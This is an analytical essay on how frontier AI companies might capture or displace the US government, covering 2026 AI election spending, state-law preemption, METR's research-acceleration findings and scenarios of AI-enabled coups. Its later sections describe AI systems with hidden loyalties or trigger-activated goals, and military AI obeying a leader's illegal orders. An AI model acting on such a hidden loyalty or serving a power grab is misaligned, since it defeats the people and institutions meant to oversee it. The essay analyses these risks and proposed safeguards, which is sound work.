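Only Congress can give the US government clear and lasting powers over frontier AI companies, and the people who run and finance those companies spent heavily on congressional elections in 2026. The government would be captured if their money bought control of its decisions. A company could also gain such control without paying anyone, if the government came to depend on it for economic growth, cloud computing or satellites.

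### What the money bought in November 2026

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The total excludes state elections, where Meta funded its own committees.

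The money came mainly from two networks that wanted different laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes both. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

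| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz | $0.86 million for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
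| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The New York primary in June probably accounts for almost half of the money that helped Democrats. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, and Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that backing such a law could lose them an election. It defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

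Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The South Carolina race helps explain the caution, because Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", turning the industry's support into a reason to vote against her.

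A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive, and about half its money went to losing candidates. Supporting a safe candidate may still earn the goodwill of a member of Congress.

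The AI groups' advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded committees in Texas, with names such as Defending Our Values, supported candidates with advertisements that never mentioned the technology. Such advertisements may help win seats, but they give the winners no mandate to deregulate AI.

Opponents of the industry talked about it much more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates that these cost $60 million. It had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the companies, so it has a reason to emphasise the issue. But Stan reports that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow's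 *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger about data centres with shaping some key races. High prices and an unpopular president would probably have cost Republicans many seats anyway.

Elon Musk did even worse, spending $446 million and winning one of 21 races outside Texas, by the count in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Two years earlier he had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the presidency and gained a position in the government. Nobody can say how much his money affected either result, but the difference suggests money can't reliably overcome voters' hostility.

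The industry could afford to spend far more. A hundred times the AI groups' total would be $7.9 billion, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's value after it went public in November. All candidates and groups together spent about $16 billion on the 2024 federal elections. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, but one bad election is weak evidence about what much larger sums would do.

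### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress passed no general law on AI, but states such as Colorado, California and New York wrote their own. Companies dislike following many sets of rules, and Leading the Future wanted Congress to override, or "preempt", the state laws. The industry had the president's support and, until the midterms, a sympathetic majority in both chambers.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
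|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House voted to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers tried again | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered lawsuits against state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband money | No court had ruled on the main question by late November 2026 |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a three-year override | They introduced a narrower bill in July |
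| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules | It asked for public comments |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws since December 2025 was a statute. An executive order can direct federal lawyers, but it cannot repeal a state's law.

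The industry's clearest success came in Colorado. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the state's 2024 AI law in court. Before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since the state had already struggled to put the original law into effect. But a company and the federal government suing the same state is more worrying than an expensive election campaign, because the state's voters can't decide the outcome of a lawsuit.

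The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, might give the industry part of what it wants. It would require the largest developers to publish their risk plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not add duties for developers in those areas. Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand, which would remove much of the bill's appeal for companies that want one national standard.

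Stopping a law is much easier than passing one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House. The companies therefore failed to override the states but also escaped most federal regulation. This doesn't prove their lobbying worked, because Congress doesn't pass most bills anyway.

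Direct lobbying costs much less than elections. In 2024 Meta reported spending $24.4 million on lobbying the federal government, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. These figures cover meetings and staff, but not the influence companies have because officials need their knowledge.

### What the government needs from the companies

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Officials lose elections when companies stop investing, so they look after business interests even if no lobbyist asks them to.

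AI investment has made this pressure unusually strong in the United States. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of economic growth. The 92% figure overstates what the country would have lost without AI. Some of the investment was unrelated to AI, and some was spent on imports, such as servers from Taiwan, which statisticians subtract when they calculate US output. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere. Even so, a president who stopped data-centre construction would risk a sharp slowdown.

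Anthropic's share offering meant that such a decision would hurt more people. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. At the shares' first-day price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. Before the sale, its owners were mostly investment funds, other companies and employees. Pension funds and ordinary savers can now buy shares too, and those that do will lose money if the government shuts down Anthropic's products again. Technology shares had already lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

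Selling shares to the public also gives the government new powers over Anthropic. Securities law requires a listed company to disclose serious risks, and regulators and shareholders can sue it for misleading them. But the law protects investors, and a model could endanger the public without much affecting the share price.

Government contracts make AI companies and the state depend on each other, though the companies currently earn little from them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, which suggests they cared more about getting agencies used to their products and earning goodwill than about revenue. Cloud computing is harder to replace than a chatbot. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email by breaking into Microsoft's cloud, and a federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company.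 The government kept buying Microsoft's services because moving its email and files elsewhere would have been slow and expensive. The Pentagon was less dependent on any one company for military cloud computing because it had divided a contract worth up to $9 billion among four.

Satellites are the clearest case of dependence on a single owner. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend his Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* reports that he refused because he feared escalation, and that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. The next year the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

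Musk and Trump tested their dependence on each other when they quarrelled in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk announced that his company SpaceX would retire the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that they could not do without most of them. Neither man carried out his threat, because the government had no good replacement for SpaceX's rockets and the company had no other customer as valuable as the government.

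### A fairer comparison of size

Claims that technology companies have outgrown countries usually compare a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Market value is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect in the future, whereas GDP is what a country produces in one year. If a company will earn profit $\pi$ every year forever and investors want a yearly return of $r$, its market value is

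$$V = \frac{\pi}{r}.$$

A company that earns $50 billion a year is worth $1 trillion if investors want a 5% annual return. It then looks as large as a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, but the country produces 20 times as much each year as the company earns. If investors accept a 4% return instead, the company's value rises to $1.25 trillion, although it has no more money to spend.

Comparing a company's yearly revenue with a government's is fairer, because both are money coming in over the same period. Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Netherlands make a good test. These are approximate figures for 2024:

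| Measure | Alphabet | Netherlands | Alphabet as a share of the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value against GDP | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 190% |
| Revenue against government revenue | $350 billion | $530 billion | 66% |

Alphabet looks almost twice as large as the Netherlands on the first measure and a third smaller on the second. Its revenue was about 7% of the $4.9 trillion that the US federal government collected that year. Even that figure overstates the company's resources, because it had to spend most of its revenue on running the business and kept about $100 billion as profit. Anthropic's record share sale raised about as much as the federal government collects in six days.

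Revenue is also an imperfect measure of power. Alphabet has to persuade people to pay it, whereas the Dutch government can force them to. But Starlink's revenue was tiny compared with the Pentagon's budget when Musk refused Ukraine's request. A small company can have great influence over a government if it controls something the government urgently needs and can't get elsewhere.

### The technopolar argument

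Ian Bremmer, who runs a political-risk consultancy, argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies were beginning to rival states in shaping it. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* quotes his claim that states had been the main actors in global affairs "for nearly 400 years" and that this was starting to change. In two of the three futures he described, companies replace governments as the leading power, and in the third a technological cold war lets states regain control.

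In 2025 Bremmer revised the argument. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rivalry with China had strengthened governments. Companies that relied on open world markets, such as Apple, had suffered, while companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, had prospered. Some technology billionaires who had once wanted to escape the state now wanted to capture it, partly because they could not develop AI on a large scale without its help. He feared a "fusion of state and tech power" in the United States that served a small elite, while in China the Communist Party controlled the companies. He thought ordinary people would have less say in both countries.

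The revision fits the evidence better than the original. Musk's months in government are the best example of fusion, and his quarrel with Trump shows how unstable it can be. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models within hours, which counts against Bremmer's claim that no government could move fast enough to restrain the AI companies.

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies both compete and cooperate, and can strengthen each other. A government may give a company subsidies and easier access to chips, and receive better surveillance or weapons in return. They also list ways a state can weaken a company, such as breaking it up, restricting its chips or cutting it off from the electricity grid. They cite Coroado, who doubts that technology companies will ever replace states but warns that they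 might "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" them.

Large companies depend on states' courts to enforce their contracts and protect their patents, on their police and armies to protect data centres, and on their trade agreements to open foreign markets. Anthropic could not have sold $81 billion of shares if buyers had doubted that a court would recognise their ownership. This dependence is easy to overlook because these arrangements work so well.

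Companies need the courts, police and markets that governments provide, which is a good reason to doubt that they will abolish states. But it is a weak reason to doubt that they will capture states, because the same need gives them a strong motive to seek influence over governments. Small countries are more exposed to this pressure, since a company can threaten to leave. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of output in 2024.

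### Forces that work against capture

Hostile public opinion is the biggest obstacle to the AI industry capturing the state through election spending. More than three-quarters of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth in a September 2026 CNN poll, and seven in ten opposed new data centres in their communities (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

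Public disapproval matters most when it affects how people vote, and few members of Congress will lose their seats over the details of an auditing rule. Data centres are more likely to affect votes because people can see them, hear them and blame them for higher electricity bills. AI companies may therefore lose on data centres but still win on technical rules that hardly anyone notices.

The companies also oppose one another. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks funded opposite sides. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts Evans's defeat in Colorado's 8th as a win for the safety-minded side only. Nvidia has lobbied to sell advanced chips to China, which Amodei opposes. These divisions make it harder for the industry to lobby as a bloc, and a politician whom one network attacks can seek money from the other. Neither effect holds where the companies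 agree, such as on the need for much more electricity. Competition between the two networks could also leave voters choosing mainly between candidates funded by some part of the industry.

Other industries can check the AI industry's power because they have their own lawyers and allies in Congress. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Factories compete with data centres for electricity. But if AI companies take over more of the economy, some of these rivals will become their customers or subsidiaries, and this check will weaken.

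### How to recognise capture

Lobbying is legal, and an industry that wins a policy argument hasn't necessarily captured the government. Britain's East India Company had allies in Parliament for decades, who delayed its loss of power but didn't prevent it. Distinguishing capture from lobbying requires looking at what the government does when its interests clearly conflict with the companies'.

Political favours to donors may be easier to miss in enforcement than in legislation, because enforcement attracts less attention. Tech Oversight alleges that technology companies helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom and that his administration then dropped investigations into them. The timing alone doesn't show a bargain, since this administration dropped many investigations. If officials abandoned, say, 60% of cases against donors and 30% of similar cases against companies that gave nothing,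 favouritism would be by far the most likely explanation. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI companies.

OpenAI's treatment suggests that political donations don't simply buy favours. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract as Anthropic lost one, which looks like favouritism, but four months later the administration made OpenAI hold back its newest model as well.

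Campaign accounts would not show capture through dependence. The best test is whether an agency can stop using a supplier and keep working. The Pentagon could drop Claude only because other companies were ready to replace it. No large agency seems to have tested how well it would work without any AI company. An agency could find out by regularly spending a week running its essential services without outside models, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

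The new Congress will provide further evidence on the industry's influence from January 2027, because many of its members campaigned against the technology companies. If it passes no AI law, that alone will show little, since Trump can veto one and the two parties disagree about much else. It would be much stronger evidence if members who had promised strict rules voted against them after the industry threatened to fund their opponents, especially if their voters still wanted those rules.

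## A company whose AI runs far ahead of everyone else's

The Pentagon could drop Claude in 2026 because it had a choice of suppliers. A company whose AI was far better than everyone else's would take that choice away.

No company had such a lead in late 2026, so nobody can test the whole scenario, but we can examine its steps separately. AI would have to speed up AI research, and a small lead would have to grow into a large one. The company would then have to turn that lead into power over people and territory before anyone stopped it.

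### Cotra's argument

Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to repair security flaws that AI finds. Auditors may need it to follow AI-run fraud, and armies to defend against intelligent drones.

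This dependence is less dangerous if a government can buy from several companies and use one company's models to check another's. Cotra thinks this safeguard could disappear in an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A company that was a few months ahead when AI first matched human researchers might soon have systems that no rival's AI could defend against. She writes that we might then have to rely entirely on Claude "to protect ourselves from Claude".

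The company could sell this AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, he or she would secretly control systems the government relied on. This would be capture, because ministers and generals would keep their posts. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military, which would make an overthrow possible. Cotra calls this plausible and says it depends on how fast AI improves.

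### How a lead of months grows

Suppose that capability is a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, such as the amount of research an AI system can do at a given cost. If the leader is $L$ months ahead and capability doubles every $D$ months, the leader's AI is better than its rival's by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

| Time for capability to double | Advantage with a three-month lead | Advantage with a six-month lead |
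|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |
| 2 weeks (counting four weeks to a month) | 64 | 4,096 |

The rate could also rise. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 2 after three months, about 3.5 after nine months and almost 9 after a year.

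These figures are only an illustration, because capability has no agreed unit and an AI that is 64 times better by one measure may be only slightly better at winning a war. The rival is also only three months behind in every row of the table, and it catches up if progress slows. A large advantage therefore gives the leader limited time to act, and the leader can rule anyone only if three months is long enough to make its position permanent.

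The company's lead could also grow if it earned more money and bought more chips, or shrink if rivals hired away its researchers, stole its models or used its products in their own research.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The best evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, a combined benchmark score, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

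METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Without human help, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core work of training models, although the company's researchers saw early "signs of life".

A doubling of speed falls far short of the bottom row of the table, where capability doubles every two weeks. If capability used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year, a company with a three-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rivals, up from 1.2. Doubling every two weeks would be 26 times the old pace. The scenario therefore depends on whether the acceleration causes further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

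Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Let $g_c$ be the growth that comes from computing power and $g_m$ the growth that comes from better methods. If total growth doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, methods must improve faster by a factor of

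$$\frac{2(g_c+g_m)-g_c}{g_m} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}.$$

This is 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of past growth and 3 if it supplied half, which matches Cotra's range. She then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress without more experiments then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she puts the necessary increase in labour today at perhaps tenfold, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

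The tenfold figure depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour counted for 70% of the result instead of half, tripling the progress on methods would take less than five times the labour. The staff's estimates are only weak support for her argument, since people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

OpenAI's figures are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Before June, its agents' total working time was less than its research staff's. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

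By November, OpenAI was reporting that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

This unevenness matters because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at the usual speed. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project could go only five times as fast. An intelligence explosion needs AI to take over nearly all of the work, including choosing what to study, and OpenAI reported in September that its people still made that choice. The trend supports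 Cotra's view, but neither company had shown that AI would soon take over the remaining human tasks.

### What people outside the companies can see

A state can stop a company from pulling far ahead only if it notices in time. METR assessed Anthropic under favourable conditions, because Anthropic had invited it and gave it unusual access. Even so, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason for a company in a race, and it would apply more strongly to a company with a larger lead.

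In August, Anthropic had given the public a milder account, writing that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

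The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

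Outsiders can learn even less from products on sale than from company reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with data from models that Anthropic was using internally.

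This also makes it hard to know how close the leading companies are. Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. They still looked close in November. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October. Three weeks later it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and another Google model third. But these rankings compare only released models. If one company releases its models immediately and another holds them back for six months, the second could be six months further ahead than it appears.

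Congress could find out more than the public can. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would give lawmakers the redacted material, but they have to know there is something worth asking for. In this case they knew because Anthropic gave METR access, which a company planning to seize power would have no reason to do.

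### Why better AI might not bring power quickly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the main case against expecting sudden change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive at the much slower pace at which people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones.

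Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of electricity in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building and the work around many small motors. If AI is similar, a company's customers, suppliers and regulators will hardly change in the three months its models take to improve 64-fold.

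METR's and OpenAI's findings fit part of this. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks and was unsure how far the result applied beyond them. Seizing power is a very open-ended task, since it depends on how soldiers, judges and foreign governments respond to something that has never happened before. Nobody can practise it thousands of times and check the answers, as an AI system can with mathematics or code.

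The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is weaker for a single company than for a whole economy. OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked within a few months, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to do the same. A company that wanted to use its AI for its own research, or for cyberattacks, would not need customers to reorganise themselves first. Building weapons in large numbers would still take factories, materials and time to correct mistakes, although better robots could shorten that time.

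Slow institutions can also help the company, because government institutions are slow too. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made this point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Checks and balances on power developed over centuries for people who work at human speed, and she doubts that they will automatically work on organisations with vast numbers of fast AI workers. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that one official can act within hours, but courts and legislatures rarely do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan conclude that governments should reform their institutions now and make society better able to withstand shocks, and Hadshar would probably agree.

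### Coups that use AI

A company that can get a country's military AI to obey it does not need to defeat the country's army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI better than the top human experts would let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Historically, a plotter has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working and most of the army at least to stay out of the way, and any of them could refuse.

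Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove these obstacles:

| Risk factor | The obstacle it removes | Who could most easily use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers and soldiers that are loyal only to a leader | People who can refuse an order | Heads of state, commanders and company chiefs |
| AI with a secret loyalty | The buyer's knowledge of whom the AI obeys | Leaders of AI projects |
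| Exclusive access to the best AI | Rivals with AI good enough to resist | Company executives and senior officials |

They can also reinforce one another. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's tools could detect. But all three require much more advanced AI than existed in 2025, and loyal or secretly loyal AI is dangerous to a state only once it does important work in the government or the armed forces.

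Having several AI companies of roughly equal ability would lower the risk without removing it. If one company supplied most of an army's AI systems, a secret loyalty built into them could be enough to displace the government, even if competitors supplied everyone else. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they meet a particular trigger, so this is more than speculation, though hiding a loyalty from a military's testers would be much harder.

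Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to plot a coup. A president already commands the armed forces lawfully and has a legitimate reason to want their AI systems to follow presidential orders promptly. During a confrontation with another country, the military might rush to deploy systems that obey both the president and the law, without anyone deciding what they should do when the two conflict. The president would then command AI systems that might obey an illegal order, without ever having openly asked for systems that would.

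This complicates the selection argument. A state that is very good at taking control of companies will also be good at taking control of their AI, which puts that AI in the hands of whoever runs the government. The skill that protects the state from companies could then make it easier for one leader to displace the rest of the government.

### Would a state let anyone build an automated army?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what its designers intend, has questioned whether a company could get far enough to attempt a takeover. Governments have the right and a strong motive to prevent rich people from building large automated armies. If Elon Musk started building thousands of automated tanks for himself, the US government would get involved, and it would examine the project much more closely if the defence establishment thought he could win. American defence contractors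 could already, in theory, equip a private army and overthrow the government, but in practice they are nowhere near being able to do so. Christiano expects that most of what stops them will keep working.

Critics replied that a defence contractor would have to organise a great many people in secret, and that an automated army needs no accomplices who might go to the FBI. A small calculation shows how much protection accomplices give. If each has a 1% chance of informing, independently of the others, a plot stays secret with a probability of

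$$0.99^n$$

for $n$ people. That is 90% for 10 people and 37% for 100, but only about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The conquistadors needed tens of thousands of allies, each with aims of their own, and a company with a loyal AI workforce might need almost nobody.

Christiano accepted that coups would be easier if plotters did not have to coordinate many people, and that armies find AI harder to inspect than ordinary weapons because it can contain hidden instructions. But he thought AI could also strengthen the law, because the same methods that make an AI loyal to one person can make it refuse illegal orders more reliably than a frightened soldier would.

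An automated army is also much easier to detect than a conspiracy. Building one takes factories, metal, chips and electricity, and for some years the suppliers will employ people who could become suspicious. Christiano therefore seems right about a company that tries to build an army from nothing, as long as the government is watching and remains willing to use force early. His argument is less reassuring if the company's advantage lies in software, because there would be no half-built weapons for inspectors to find.

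It also gives little protection against people who already control an army. One of Christiano's critics worried less about Musk than about generals or a head of state inheriting forces that an earlier administration had automated without enough safeguards. Inspectors would not find those machines suspicious, because the government bought them. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Both rules would be easier to introduce before an army automates.

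### Company-led and government-led projects

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares three kinds of organisation that could be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI): a private company, a project led by one government and a project shared among several governments. It considers the case in which the first to succeed gains enough of an advantage to effectively govern the world.

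A private company is the least likely of these to end up in that position. Its home government has far more physical force, can watch what it is doing, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the company's power becomes obvious. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries might demand a share of the technology by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking equipment. A group of governments that included all the important chip suppliers would be even harder to restrain.

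Forethought nevertheless prefers a government-led project, because it expects that a company would be the worst ruler if it won. Company boards are not designed to govern a population, and a chief executive with obedient AI might soon be able to ignore the board. Power would at best belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to seize a successful private project, perhaps in haste and without involving other countries. It would rather have a coalition of democracies plan a project in advance, under temporary rules that they must later renegotiate, so that no single government could turn it into a dictatorship.

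So the organisation least likely to rule the world would also, in Forethought's view, rule it worst. Whether the lower likelihood outweighs the worse rule depends on how large the difference in likelihood is, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and applies them only to the world-government scenario. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which considers more ordinary seizures of power, advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

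The comparison assumes that the home government can see what the company is doing and act before it is too late. The US government acted quickly enough in June 2026, but METR's experience suggests that seeing what a company is doing is harder. Government action could also achieve less than expected. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. If a state banned one dangerous model, the company might move its computing power to the next.

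### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra rejects keeping several companies at the same level as a main strategy for stopping one from dominating, because a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and because keeping them there would be difficult for anyone. She suggests two other rules.

One proposed rule would require a company to sell to anyone whatever models it uses internally. Its rivals and the government could then defend themselves with AI as good as the company's, and outsiders would know how far ahead it was. But the rule would also give criminals and hostile governments the most capable and least familiar models. In June 2026 the US government was instead trying to limit who could use such models.

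Testing would also cause delay. If a company could not release a new model or use it internally during a 30-day review, it would lose little at today's pace of progress. But if capability doubled every two weeks, by the end of the review its staff would be working with AI less than a quarter as capable as the model being held back. A company in another country would not have to wait. Letting the company use the model internally during the review would avoid this problem, but it would restore the private lead that the rule is meant to prevent.

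Even if everyone had access to the same model, those with more computing power to run it would be more powerful. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Someone who can run ten copies of a model would struggle to defend against an owner running 100,000. Cotra's rule would therefore help large governments and rival companies much more than small countries, which could buy the same AI but not enough chips to run it at that scale.

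Her other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. This deals more directly with secret loyalties and, unlike the sales rule, does not spread dangerous abilities. It would also stop a company's AI from helping a president who gave plainly illegal orders.

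But people often disagree about what the law requires. In 2026, two courts reached different results on the Pentagon's closely related measures against Anthropic. An AI system in the middle of a coup could not wait months for a ruling. A government can also change the law. If a ruler first got a compliant legislature to extend his powers, models trained to obey the law would help him use those powers. Models that refused on ethical grounds might stop him, but then their developer would be deciding which laws they should obey.

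Both rules need an independent body to check that companies comply, which may be their greatest burden. METR took 11 weeks to assess one company that cooperated. During that time Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. If capability were doubling every two weeks, a company's AI would improve about 45-fold during an 11-week inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to stay in the company permanently. They would need AI good enough to examine its models and a legal right to the information that METR could only request.

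## Oil states, surveillance and governments that need their people less

Inspectors who kept an AI company from overthrowing a government would not keep that government dependent on its citizens. A government that earned its money from AI and used AI to police the streets would need much less from its citizens. The state would keep all its offices but might serve different people.

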